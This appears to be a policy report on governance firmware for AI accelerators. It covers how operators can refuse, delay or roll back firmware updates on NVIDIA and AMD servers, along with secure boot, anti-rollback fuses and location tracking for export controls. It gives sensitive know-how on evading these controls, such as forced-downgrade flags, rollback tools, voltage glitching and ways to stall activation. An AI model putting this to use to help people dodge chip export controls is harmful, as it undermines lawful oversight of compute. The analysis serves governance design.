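# Operator refusal, delay and rollback of governance firmware on AI accelerators

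## Governance firmware and the operator's choices

AI accelerators are the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, and a typical server holds eight of them. An accelerator needs both firmware, which is low-level code stored on the device, and a driver, which is the host software through which the operating system and applications use the device. Manufacturers release new versions of both several times a year, mostly to fix faults and close security holes.

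Governance firmware is a firmware or driver release that lets someone other than the operator verify or limit the use of an accelerator. Some researchers want to use it to govern chips that customers already own, because an update can be deployed sooner than new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that a scheme to disable unlicensed chips could reach existing accelerators as an update within about a year, while a sturdier version in new hardware would take two to four years. The new hardware would then have to displace the old. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work until chips without the feature no longer matter for frontier AI development.

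Governance firmware constrains the operator, meaning whoever administers the servers that hold the accelerators and decides what goes onto them. An update has no effect until that same operator installs it. Under NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for its own eight-GPU server, for example, the operator runs the update command with the server's administrator password and then power-cycles the machine.

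### The layers of an eight-GPU server

People speak of "the firmware" of an accelerator as if it were one program. For the GPU tray alone, the part of the server that carries the eight GPUs, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* (July 2026) lists seven separate pieces. The motherboard has its own set, which in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* runs from the system BIOS down to the power supplies. The layers that matter most for governance are these:

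| Layer | What it does | Where the code comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware (VBIOS) | Starts the GPU and sets its basic configuration | NVIDIA, which signs it |
| Root of trust (ERoT in NVIDIA's lists) | Performs the first check of firmware at start-up | NVIDIA's update package |
| NVSwitch, PCIe switches and retimers | Carry data between the GPUs and to the rest of the server | NVIDIA's update package, though some of the parts are Broadcom's or Astera Labs' |
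| Baseboard management controller | A small separate computer for remote administration, through which firmware updates usually arrive | The server's maker: NVIDIA on a DGX, Dell on a Dell machine |
| Driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | NVIDIA writes it; the operator chooses the version |

The company that makes a component usually also signs its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make parts for a single accelerator, and suggest that a governance function could therefore go into a networking or management component without the help of the company that designed the accelerator. It is harder to tell how well each of the smaller parts checks signatures. Petrie found the public documentation on the security of AI chips "quite limited", even for the main processors.

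The server's manufacturer can also affect when a customer gets governance firmware. NVIDIA sells its eight-GPU baseboard, the HGX, to other server makers. According to Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, a Dell customer can install the baseboard's firmware as a Dell package, through Dell's management controller. A customer who relies on that route would have to wait for Dell to package a governance release from NVIDIA.

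The driver is the weak layer because it runs on a host computer that the operator controls completely. Petrie and Aarne class such software as easy to modify or replace, so most serious proposals put the decisive check in firmware.

### What secure boot prevents

Secure boot checks at start-up that firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The manufacturer computes the signature from the finished firmware image with a private key that only it holds. The device can verify that signature but holds nothing that would let anyone produce a new one. When the server powers on, the root of trust checks the stored image against the signature. If anyone has altered the image, the check fails and the device does not start. On the H100 NVL, according to the NVIDIA product brief that Petrie quotes, a separate security chip "authenticates the contents of the GPU firmware ROM" before the GPU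 may boot.

An operator who dislikes a licence check in the new firmware therefore cannot remove the check and load the modified version. For the same reason, a government that wants governance firmware on NVIDIA's GPUs cannot write its own. Petrie and Aarne expect any such update to need substantial help from the chip's designer.

The signature shows who issued the firmware image and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the image is current. An image that NVIDIA signed in 2023 still passes the check today unless NVIDIA has revoked the key or the chip has a rule against old versions. Secure boot therefore does not detect an operator who leaves the old firmware in place, because that operator has not tampered with anything. For this reason, Petrie's design adds an anti-rollback ratchet, a counter that can only rise and that blocks firmware below a set version. On chips already sold,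 though, he proposes that the owner raise the ratchet when first installing the new firmware. This prevents an operator who has updated from returning to the old firmware, but does not affect an operator who never updates.

Secure boot also has limits. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment of the signature check so that a forged image passes. An attacker could also use a stolen signing key or bribe an employee at the manufacturer. Petrie regards physical attacks as hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips, which is roughly the scale that matters for training large models. An operator who only wants to avoid a new feature does not need to defeat secure boot.

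### The proposed features, and what vendors require today

Three features recur in the proposals:

- **Location verification** is a rough check of where a chip is: a server at a known place sends it a signal, and the time until the reply arrives sets an upper limit on the distance.
- **Offline licensing** makes a chip stop computing unless it receives a fresh signed licence, which can reach it without a network.
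- **Usage reporting** gives an outsider a verifiable statement about the work done on the chips, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without exposing the model or the data.

Petrie worked out offline licensing specifically as a firmware update. The other descriptions come from two broader surveys that mostly concern future hardware: *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues. However, CNAS wrote that the industry could implement country-level location verification immediately.

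As of early December 2026, no maker of data-centre accelerators appears to have shipped any of these as compulsory firmware. The nearest thing is Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA monitoring service that went from optional to partly compulsory in about a year. The restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, which Petrie mentions, are a precedent of sorts, but they applied to its consumer gaming line.

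NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025 as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. PC Guide's *nvidia can now track the location of ai gpus*, relaying Reuters, explained that the software could estimate a chip's location from the communication delay to NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. The service became generally available in May 2026. In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol their chips to become official NVIDIA partners, which brings preferential access to supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* and Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) both covered Bloomberg's report. According to Infobae, the tool otherwise remained voluntary and by default did not oblige anyone to share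 a chip's location with NVIDIA or the US government.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA widened the rule, announcing that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls.

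This is a real change, but it is host software rather than governance firmware. According to NVIDIA's technical description, the customer installs the program on the host with an ordinary Linux package manager, although some headlines described it as hardware tracking. It reads data and changes nothing on the machine. Cryptographic attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own firmware and configuration, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor an H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, but cannot use attestation to confirm that it is genuine.

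The tool is compulsory only because of NVIDIA's commercial leverage. Chips still work without it. Coverage is also modest. NVIDIA counts over 100,000 GPUs in the service, and O'Gara and colleagues had already given more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a single frontier developer uses. Legislation may go further. The Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law when Bloomberg reported on it on 4 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

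### Refusal, delay and rollback

An operator who does not want governance firmware can never install the update (refusal), install it late (delay), or install it and then return to an older version (rollback).

Refusing an update takes no skill. The chip keeps working, and any consequences come later and from elsewhere. Delay is harder to judge, because it looks like refusal until the operator installs the update, and because honest operators delay too. Updates interrupt work, so operators are reluctant to install them in the middle of a training run. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* prescribes a cold reset of the whole system after an update to the GPU tray, and for some components the operator must cut the mains power.

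Rollback requires more than refusal or delay, because the operator needs a copy of the older signed image and a device that still accepts it. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as a new release that causes crashes. But an operator can also install the update, pass an inspection and then roll back, so proof that a chip ran the right firmware in March is weak evidence that it was still running it in April.

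Operators also face this choice with every release. Petrie warns that a single vulnerable signed version remains exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners last updated before the fix. An operator could accept the first governance release in good faith, learn of a vulnerability in it, and refuse the second.

### Four kinds of operator

How much any of this matters depends on who runs the chips.

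The first kind of operator cooperates and installs updates promptly, often for reasons unrelated to governance. Lambda and IREN, two GPU cloud companies, tried Fleet Intelligence before its general release, and Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its early warning of failing hardware.

A second kind of operator is reluctant but law-abiding, and does what a law or contract demands, though perhaps no sooner than it must. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) shows something of this attitude in an interview with Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts. His firm, an NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia, supplies such operators. Rudometkin called the new US export rules "another hurdle" and worried about delays for honest customers, but said the firm would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped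 win approvals. Operators like this respond to incentives as long as they still want something from the vendor or the government.

The third runs an air-gapped site, a data centre with no network connection to the outside. This operator may be entirely willing to cooperate, but a service that streams data to NVIDIA's cloud cannot work there, and someone has to carry every firmware file in. Offline licensing suits the site better. Petrie suggests that the owner could collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the regulator, by email if need be.

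The fourth holds diverted chips, which have reached a user or country that export controls bar from having them. CNAS cites a reported case of 2,400 AI chips that a smuggler ordered through a shell company in Malaysia, installed in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped to China. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises later charges by US prosecutors, so far unproven, involving a larger sum. They allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, while replicas stood in for them at inspections. According to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* (2026), Bloomberg found NVIDIA's newer Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, in servers that Gigabyte had made and shipped to a customer in Malaysia.

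Export-control proposals mainly target this last operator, who has the least reason to install anything, because location verification would expose the chips and offline licensing would disable them unless the operator deceived the regulator. The firmware already on the chips has a valid signature.

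## How an update is installed, and where an operator can decline or wait

NVIDIA publishes a detailed update procedure for its own eight-GPU servers, the DGX H100 and DGX H200. Operators would most likely install a governance release on these machines the same way. At five points in the procedure, nothing further happens until the operator acts.

### From release to activation

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists six releases from April 2025 to July 2026, two to four months apart. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for these servers, "Firmware download is not automatic", and the operator has to fetch each package from a support portal. Dell's *PowerEdge* guidance on GPU firmware also has customers look up the right file by hand. An operator who never visits the portal therefore declines the update by default, perhaps without knowing that it exists.

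The operator then has to clear the server of work. NVIDIA tells operators to stop all GPU activity before updating. Even nvidia-smi, the standard command for displaying a GPU's status, can block a GPU firmware update, and a heavy workload during the update can leave a component unusable. The update software warns the operator if the machine is too busy.

The update command then treats the GPU tray as one target and writes new firmware to its GPUs, NVSwitches, roots of trust and other parts in parallel.

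After an operator writes new firmware, the GPUs keep running the old version until the operator cold-resets the server. The root of trust switches to its new version only after someone cuts the mains power, which NVIDIA says to do by unplugging every power supply for five to six minutes. An operator could therefore flash the tray and restart the server without activating a governance feature that depended on new code in the root of trust.

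| What the operator must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Download the package | No new firmware reaches the site |
| Stop all GPU activity | The update may fail |
| Run the update command | The package sits unused on a disk |
| Cold-reset the server | The new firmware is on the tray, but the GPUs run the old version |
| Cut the mains power | The root of trust runs its old version |

An operator with many servers can list them in one file and update them together, so the work does not grow in proportion to the number of servers. The documented procedure includes no step that NVIDIA performs remotely or that reports the result to NVIDIA. The operator checks the installed versions with the same tool that installed them.

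Updates can also fail when the operator is trying to install them. NVIDIA gives an example in which the process stopped at 98%, and the remedy is to try again. An operator who doesn't want an update could use failures like that as an excuse to delay it for some time.

### One package for the whole tray

NVIDIA requires DGX H100 operators to flash the entire GPU tray, so they cannot update only the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the newer DGX B200 contain the same rule. Similarly, updating a management controller on one of Lenovo's compute trays automatically also updates the processor and GPU firmware.

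Bundling matters for governance because it prevents operators from choosing which changes to install. If NVIDIA put a location check in the GPU firmware and a fix for NVSwitch crashes in the same package, an operator who wanted the fix would have to take the location check too. Security patches could have the same effect. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* describes a GPU tray package with security updates for potential vulnerabilities, and an operator who declined that package would have to do without them.

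Bundling only puts pressure on an operator who wants something else in the package, though. The July 2026 release for the H100 and H200 contained no GPU tray fixes, and NVIDIA shipped the same tray package as in March, so an operator who had installed it in March lost nothing by skipping it in July. The motherboard's firmware comes in a separate package, so the operator could also have installed July's improvements to the management controller without updating the GPU tray. If older products need fewer fixes, bundling will put less pressure on operators of the chips that a retrofit is meant to reach.

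NVIDIA lists whole-tray flashing among its "functional issues", presenting the rule as a product limitation, and does not claim that it protects anything. If large customers objected to a governance feature, NVIDIA could presumably offer them a package with only the fixes, unless a law or its own policy prohibited it. Bundling also does not ensure that the new firmware stays installed, because NVIDIA documents a way to force a downgrade.

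### Required intermediate versions

Some servers cannot go straight to the latest firmware. Supermicro, which builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs, says that if an H100's firmware is older than version 1.1.2, an attempt to install a newer release fails with the error "Please update to v1.1.2 first". The operator must install 1.1.2 and the matching retimer firmware before the latest version. Supermicro directs customers to its technical support for the intermediate file.

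NVIDIA has similar requirements for its own machines, for different reasons. An operator updating a DGX H100 from version 1.0.0 or 1.1.1 to 24.09.1 must first install 1.1.3 to get all critical security changes. An operator who skips that step must do a factory reset. On the DGX B200, early and recent versions of the GPU firmware use incompatible data structures, so a direct update may fail, and NVIDIA tells operators to install an intermediate version first. The archive in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* includes a separate "transition package" for the GPU tray, apparently for this purpose.

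Operators who have waited longest may need two rounds of flashing and resetting, where a punctual operator needs one. On a Supermicro server, they may also have to ask the manufacturer's support desk for a file. A cooperative operator can do this easily enough, but someone holding diverted chips is unlikely to ask, and an operator who has lost vendor support may get no answer.

A vendor could also use this mechanism for governance by making the first governance release a required step, so that every later version installs only on servers that have already installed that release. No existing required step seems to have this purpose. The method would not work on an operator who is content to stay on the last version before that release.

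### What the downtime costs

All eight GPUs in a server stop while the operator updates its tray. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers therefore loses 10,000 GPU-minutes, or about 167 GPU-hours, for each minute that every server is down. NVIDIA puts the July 2026 tray update at 11 minutes and 11 seconds, slightly less than the 12 minutes in its *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* (2024). Updating the motherboard takes much longer than updating the tray.

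| Work on each server | Time per server | GPU-hours lost across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| GPU tray, July 2026 release | 11 min 11 s | about 1,860 |
| GPU tray, August 2024 release | 12 min | 2,000 |
| GPU tray, then motherboard tray with parallel updating, July 2026 | 79 min 46 s | about 13,300 |
| Both trays and the ConnectX-7 network cards, by NVIDIA's general estimate | about 2 hours | 20,000 |

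The fleet could deliver 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year. The tray update uses about 0.002% of that and the two-hour version about 0.023%, so flashing time alone is a poor reason to refuse an update.

Clearing jobs off the servers probably loses more GPU time than flashing the tray. If each server is idle for one hour while its work finishes and the operator then checks it, the fleet loses 10,000 GPU-hours, over five times the loss from flashing. A large training run makes this worse because it spreads one job over many servers, and removing one can interrupt the whole job. Restarting also takes time. NVIDIA says the management controller usually returns within three minutes after a mains power cut but can take ten.

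*From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck et al., 2026) describes how Meta updates a network card of its own design on hundreds of thousands of general-purpose servers. Before releasing new firmware, Meta tests it for about two weeks on real hardware against several versions of the driver and the operating system's kernel. A maintenance system then updates the servers in batches, moving their work elsewhere, installing the firmware and returning them to service. At best, the system covers 90% of the fleet in about 60 days.

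Meta later built a tool that targets particular servers and used it to complete one rollout in under four weeks. The tool still limits how many servers in a region can be out of service at once. It also had to handle the 5–10% of the fleet that the ordinary system could not reach because a neighbouring server that shared the equipment was under repair.

These figures are for servers, not accelerators. An AI cluster may be easier to test because its machines are more alike, but its jobs are harder to move. The figures still give an idea of how a large, competent operator handles an update when it wants the update and wrote the firmware itself. If a government required installation within two weeks, many honest operators would miss the deadline. If it allowed three months, a reluctant operator could delay for most of that time without standing out.

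### Who decides when the chips are rented

On a rented server, one company administers the machine and another uses it, and either may be able to delay an update. Oracle, for example, rents out groups of servers whose GPUs are joined by NVLink switches, and calls each group a GPU memory fabric. All the devices in a fabric need compatible firmware, so Oracle manages the versions as a bundle and can upgrade them automatically.

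Customers can select, or "pin", a firmware bundle from those available, according to Oracle's *GPU Memory Fabric Firmware Pinning*. Their selection takes precedence over Oracle's own process for choosing the target of an automated upgrade. Oracle says this gives customers more control over how fast they move to newer firmware.

A customer can also delay an update without pinning anything, because Oracle cannot upgrade or downgrade a fabric while any of the customer's clusters is running on it. Oracle installs the chosen firmware only after the customer terminates every cluster on the fabric. If the fabric is already empty, the process starts 15 to 30 minutes after the customer picks a new bundle.

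A rule that required Oracle to install governance firmware would therefore conflict with Oracle's promises to its customers. Oracle could get around those promises, presumably by withdrawing older bundles from the list it supplies, or by changing its terms so that customers had to release their fabrics by a certain date. That would interrupt paying customers, but it would be much easier than persuading each of them separately. A cloud company of this kind is a convenient place for a regulator to apply pressure, provided its contracts leave it free to act.

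### How late updates are in practice

No published study appears to measure how quickly operators update accelerators in data centres. The available evidence is about related hardware, and manufacturers caused much of the delay it documents.

The closest comparison is Meta's experience with network cards from outside vendors. Gupta and colleagues count about 14 serious incidents involving vendor firmware over six years, which took a median of 20 weeks to resolve. One vendor took 52 weeks to deliver a fix for a bug that could make every server on a shared card unreachable. The workaround for another bug took 22 months to reach the whole fleet. This is a small sample from a single company, though the company had a strong incentive to fix these problems quickly.

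The evidence on baseboard management controllers consists of individual cases. SC Media reported that the security company Eclypsium found servers from Quanta Cloud Technology still vulnerable to Pantsdown, a flaw in these controllers rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, three years after it came to light. The report gives no sample size, so it cannot show how common unfixed flaws like this are.

Fixes for accelerator servers can also be slow. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1*, from January 2026, fixes potential vulnerabilities in the management controller that have 2021 and 2022 numbers in the public catalogue of security flaws. Even an operator who installed every release on its first day would have received those fixes years after the flaws got their numbers.

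The best measurements of delay in GPU driver updates come from phones. *Keep Me Updated* (2024) examined Android firmware images containing 792 distinct GPU driver versions. In 82% of the images, the driver was outdated, meaning that another device with the same GPU already used a newer one. The median delay was 281 days for Qualcomm's GPUs and 231 days for ARM's. These figures do not apply to data centres, because a phone's owner normally gets the driver from the phone's manufacturer as part of a system update, while a data centre's operator chooses its own.

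Delays of several months are common even when nobody objects to the update, and that pattern does carry over. If an inspector finds six-month-old firmware on a server, that alone is little evidence that the operator is resisting.

### NVIDIA's own monitoring software

Most of this procedure does not apply to Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, because it is host software. An administrator installs its agent, a small program that collects data, and enrols the servers. The customer then sees the fleet on a dashboard, which, according to TechSpot, also shows where the GPUs are.

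Customers do not have to install the agent, except for the cloud companies that NVIDIA now requires to use it. NVIDIA offers the service for free and has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. An administrator can remove the agent as easily as any other program.

The service could help a government or vendor find old firmware but could not replace it. On the GPU generations that support attestation, NVIDIA checks daily whether a GPU's configuration is genuine and up to date. An operator who learns from the dashboard that a GPU is out of date still has to download the package, clear the server and flash the tray.

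Location verification in firmware would be harder to remove, but it would have to go through that procedure first. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars to roll out and that a systematic implementation could take as little as six months. The scheme would also need 100 to 500 servers at known locations to measure signal delays, at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The article does not say how much time these estimates allow for operators to install the update. If operators took as long as Meta does with its network cards, installation would add one to two months, even if all of them were willing.

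## Anti-rollback fuses and the return to old firmware

An anti-rollback ratchet is meant to stop an operator from returning to an older release whose signature is still valid. The clearest public description is NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which covers the company's DRIVE chips for cars. Data-centre GPUs may work differently, but the automotive design shows what a ratchet can do and what it requires.

### How the automotive ratchet works

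Every firmware image for a DRIVE chip has a security version in its header. The signature covers that number, so an operator cannot raise it on an old image. The chip keeps a number of its own in fuses, which nobody can reset once they are set. At start-up it compares the two:

- If the image's number is lower than the chip's, the chip abandons the boot and either tries its second copy of the firmware or enters recovery mode.
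- If the numbers are equal, the image boots.
- If the image's number is higher, the image boots, and NVIDIA recommends raising the fuses to match.

Installing a new release and raising the ratchet are therefore separate steps. The bootloader raises the ratchet only if the company that built the device around the chip has set an opt-in fuse. It also checks the voltage and temperature, and if either is out of range, it continues booting without setting any fuses and tries again at the next start. The chip holds two copies of its boot firmware, and the bootloader raises the ratchet only as far as the older copy allows, so that the spare copy stays usable.

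A chip can thus run a new release for weeks with its ratchet still at the old value, so Petrie wants proof that the ratchet has risen as well as proof of which firmware is running.

The opt-in fuse gives the device's maker less protection than it seems to. NVIDIA notes that the check is "software enforced only", which means that the bootloader's own code reads the fuse and applies the check. A later bootloader could presumably skip the check.

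On chips with a certain security fuse set, the bootloader also locks all fuse-setting before the operating system starts. The lock is meant to stop an intruder who controls the operating system from raising the ratchet above the security version of every existing release. If that happened, the chip would not start until NVIDIA signed a release with a higher version. Such an attack could disable thousands of accelerators in a data centre without physical access to them. A governance scheme that let an outsider raise ratchets remotely would need a similar safeguard.

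Which code makes the comparison also matters. In a loader check, the code that loads an image compares the numbers before the image runs. In a self-check, the image checks its own version after it starts. A self-check cannot block a release that NVIDIA wrote before adding the check. Most NVIDIA-supplied DRIVE components have both, but NVIDIA documents only the self-check for one group of small processors and lists the loader check as to be determined. A retrofit would have to block releases already in circulation, so it would be safest where the loader already makes the comparison.

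### Three releases and two chips

Suppose release 1 has no governance features, release 2 adds a licence check, and release 3 fixes a flaw in that check. Their security versions are 1, 2 and 3. Chips A and B both leave the factory with release 1 and a ratchet at 1. The operator of chip A installs each release and lets the ratchet rise, while the operator of chip B installs nothing.

| Image | Chip A after release 2 (ratchet at 2) | Chip A after release 3 (ratchet at 3) | Chip B (ratchet at 1) |
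|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1, no licence check | Refuses to boot | Refuses to boot | Boots |
| Release 2, flawed licence check | Boots | Refuses to boot | Boots |
| Release 3, repaired licence check | Boots | Boots | Boots |

The ratchet on chip A prevents the operator from returning to release 1. The ratchet on chip B also works, but it stays at 1 because nobody has installed the code that would raise it. Chip B will keep running release 1 no matter how many higher-numbered releases NVIDIA publishes. Only some other pressure, such as a new driver that does not work with release 1, could make its operator update.

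Even on chip A, whether an operator can roll back depends on the security version numbers NVIDIA assigns. If release 2 had kept security version 1, the operator could have gone back to release 1. For the automotive chips, NVIDIA says it may raise the level when someone finds a security hole, depending on how critical the hole is. A licence check doesn't fix a security hole, so NVIDIA would have to decide that governance features also justify raising the level, or a law would have to require it.

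### When an old signed release has a flaw

If the operator of chip A learns of the flaw in release 2 and stays on that release, the chip can still run without a licence, even though its governance firmware is validly signed and its anti-rollback fuses block release 1. The chip would pass an inspection that checked only whether governance firmware was present. A rule would therefore have to require a minimum security version, and that minimum would have to rise after every serious flaw.

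Chip B's operator has even more choice, and can pick the weakest later release if an outside requirement makes release 1 impractical.

Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly before it ships. If a flaw still turns up, the manufacturer should fix it, instruct owners to update, and raise the ratchet so that the flawed version stops working. The plan is weakest where it relies on owners to update. Even if every operator were willing and moved as fast as Meta does with its network cards, about 1,000 accelerators in a fleet of 10,000 would still accept the flawed release two months after the fix.

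The manufacturer could also revoke the key that signed the flawed release. This blocks every image signed with that key, but only after the chip receives the revocation, presumably through another update.

Attackers have also broken firmware signing schemes on chips from several manufacturers. Anti-rollback fuses don't stop an attacker who can forge the signature on a version number.

### How long the fuses last

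A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a set of fuses cannot count in ordinary binary. Going from 1 to 2 in binary turns 01 into 10, which requires resetting the right-hand bit to 0. The fuses that a DRIVE chip can set after it leaves the factory therefore work like tally marks, with one fuse for each step.

Most of these counters have 32 fuses and so allow 32 steps. They last eight years at one step a quarter, or 32 months at one step a month. Some of the smaller processors on the chip have only 16 fuses each, so their counters last half as long.

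Once all the anti-rollback fuses have been used, the manufacturer can still publish new firmware and the chip can still run it. But the minimum firmware level the chip accepts can no longer rise, so the operator can return to any release at or above that level.

NVIDIA releases firmware for the DGX H100 and H200 about once a quarter. If each release used one fuse, 32 fuses would last roughly eight years, which is probably longer than an accelerator stays useful for frontier training. Many releases, such as the one in July 2026 that left the GPU tray unchanged, would not need a fuse. The fuses would run short only if the manufacturer had to fix governance flaws every few weeks.

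NVIDIA's DRIVE chips have a second set of fuses, which hold a number that NVIDIA sets on the production line and software cannot change. Because NVIDIA writes this number only once, it can use ordinary binary, and for the main boot firmware seven bits hold any value from 0 to 127. The chip adds this number to the one in the first set of fuses. A chip made after 16 steps can therefore start with 16 in its factory fuses and all 32 of the others unused. Chips already in data centres could use only the fuses they have.

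None of these figures come from the H100. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 has protected memory that stores a minimum firmware version, but could not establish how much room is left. His scheme might need some of that memory to count used licences.

### Unsupported, blocked by software or blocked by fuses

A manufacturer may describe a downgrade as impossible or unsupported for different reasons, and whether a determined operator can reinstall the old firmware depends on the reason.

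| Kind of limit | What happens when the operator tries | Who can remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | The old version may install and run, but the vendor does not help if it fails | The operator, by accepting the risk |
| Software block | The update program or management controller rejects the old package | Whoever controls that software, sometimes the operator |
| Fuse block | The chip refuses to boot the old image, even if it is already in storage | Nobody, though the vendor can sign a newer image |

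The best evidence that fuses block rollback on a current NVIDIA accelerator is a passage Petrie quotes from the product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card. The passage lists "rollback protection" among the functions of the card's security chip. It does not specify the ratchet's current level, which releases raised it or how an operator could raise it. It is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the GPUs on the eight-GPU board have the same protection.

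Older cards also had rollback protection. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* announced versions of six cards, including the 80 GB A100, that lacked the external security chip because of a supply shortage. According to NVIDIA, these versions kept rollback protection because the GPU has its own root of trust, but they lost key revocation and firmware attestation. Two A100 cards in the same data centre could therefore differ in whether they can reject a revoked key, and a regulator would need their part numbers to tell them apart.

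It is less clear whether the firmware that runs after the first stage is protected against rollback. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver gives the root of trust on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU the location of the next piece of firmware in the server's memory, and the root of trust checks that firmware's signature. The documentation describes no version counter at this point, but it is written for driver developers and may omit one that exists. If there is no counter, an operator could return to an older version of this firmware by installing an older driver.

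NVIDIA's material on confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server, is similarly incomplete. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list software rollback among the attacks the mode is meant to counter, but do not describe a ratchet. A ratchet might stop the rollback, or the customer might see the old version in an attestation report and refuse to send data. In the second case, the operator could still roll the GPU back and use it for its own work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) names the lack of public specifications as an obstacle to analysing the system.

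#### The limit at HGX Hopper 1.8.0

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives the most specific rollback limit for the H100 generation. For operators who use Secure AI, NVIDIA's name for these confidential modes, rolling back from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". NVIDIA does not explain why.

The reason may be a fuse that 1.8.0 sets, update software that blocks the downgrade, or incompatibility between these modes and older firmware. Incompatibility would fit NVIDIA's release notes for the modes (2025), which give 1.8.0 as the minimum version for the H100 and H200.

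The wording also leaves open whether the limit applies to operators who do not use Secure AI. NVIDIA says that the host can switch confidential computing on or off. If the limit applies only in that mode, an operator could switch the mode off and then downgrade, but this would not work if 1.8.0 sets a fuse. A government that wanted to build on the H100's downgrade limit would want to ask NVIDIA about this early. An engineer with a spare server could also test it by attempting the downgrade and noting whether the update tool rejects the package or the GPU fails to start.

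NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* use the same ambiguous wording for network cards, describing downgrades to versions before 40.45.1020 as "not supported". The notice is in a list of changes that break compatibility or end support for a feature. This suggests that the older firmware is incompatible, but does not rule out that the card blocks its installation.

#### The retimer in the 2026 bundles

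The limit on retimers goes beyond a lack of support. NVIDIA warns DGX H100 and H200 operators that after they install bundle 26.07.2, the retimer firmware will fail to downgrade if they try to return to an earlier bundle. NVIDIA calls this a "design limitation".

This limit on the retimer is probably not a ratchet, because the retimer firmware has the same version number in the old and new bundles, and a ratchet like the one on DRIVE chips accepts an image whose number equals its own. The limit also has little value for governance, because the operator would end up with the same retimer firmware either way. NVIDIA reports a failure only for the retimer, so the GPU firmware in the older bundle may still install.

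#### Rollback tools from NVIDIA and AMD

NVIDIA lets operators downgrade the firmware on its own servers. Under the procedure in the *DGX H100 Firmware Update Guide* (NVIDIA, 2024), the operator sets a ForceUpdate flag on the management controller, installs the older package, and then clears the flag. Setting the flag takes one command and the controller's administrator password. The 2026 edition still has a chapter on forced downgrades, and NVIDIA has published one for the newer DGX B200.

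The existence of the flag suggests that the controller normally rejects older packages. This software block prevents accidental downgrades, but an operator who objects to governance firmware can use the flag to turn it off. The flag cannot reset a fuse, however. If the GPU has fuses that set a minimum security version above the old image's, the controller might write the image successfully, but the GPU would still not boot it.

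AMD makes rollback even easier. Its July guide to the AMD FW Flash tool (AMD, 2026) gives commands for returning to earlier firmware on the MI50, MI100, MI210, MI250 and MI350 accelerators. If the operator doesn't specify a version, the tool restores the one the accelerator shipped with. An MI250 can go from its sixth maintenance update to its factory release in one step. The tool also saves a copy of the old firmware before each update, and AMD advises operators to archive it.

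The guide does not mention fuses or cover the MI300. AMD's chips may have a ratchet that AMD has not raised between these releases, or AMD may have kept all of these releases above the ratchet's current level. Either way, AMD expects customers to return to older firmware and supports them when they do. If it released governance firmware under the same policy, an operator could easily remove it after an inspection. To prevent this, AMD would need a ratchet and would have to raise it. Removing older releases from the tool would not be enough, because operators may have their own copies.

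### Who controls the ratchet

Only NVIDIA signs the firmware for its data-centre GPUs, so it sets the security version in each image. The operator can decline to install a release but cannot make the GPU enforce a rule that NVIDIA has not written.

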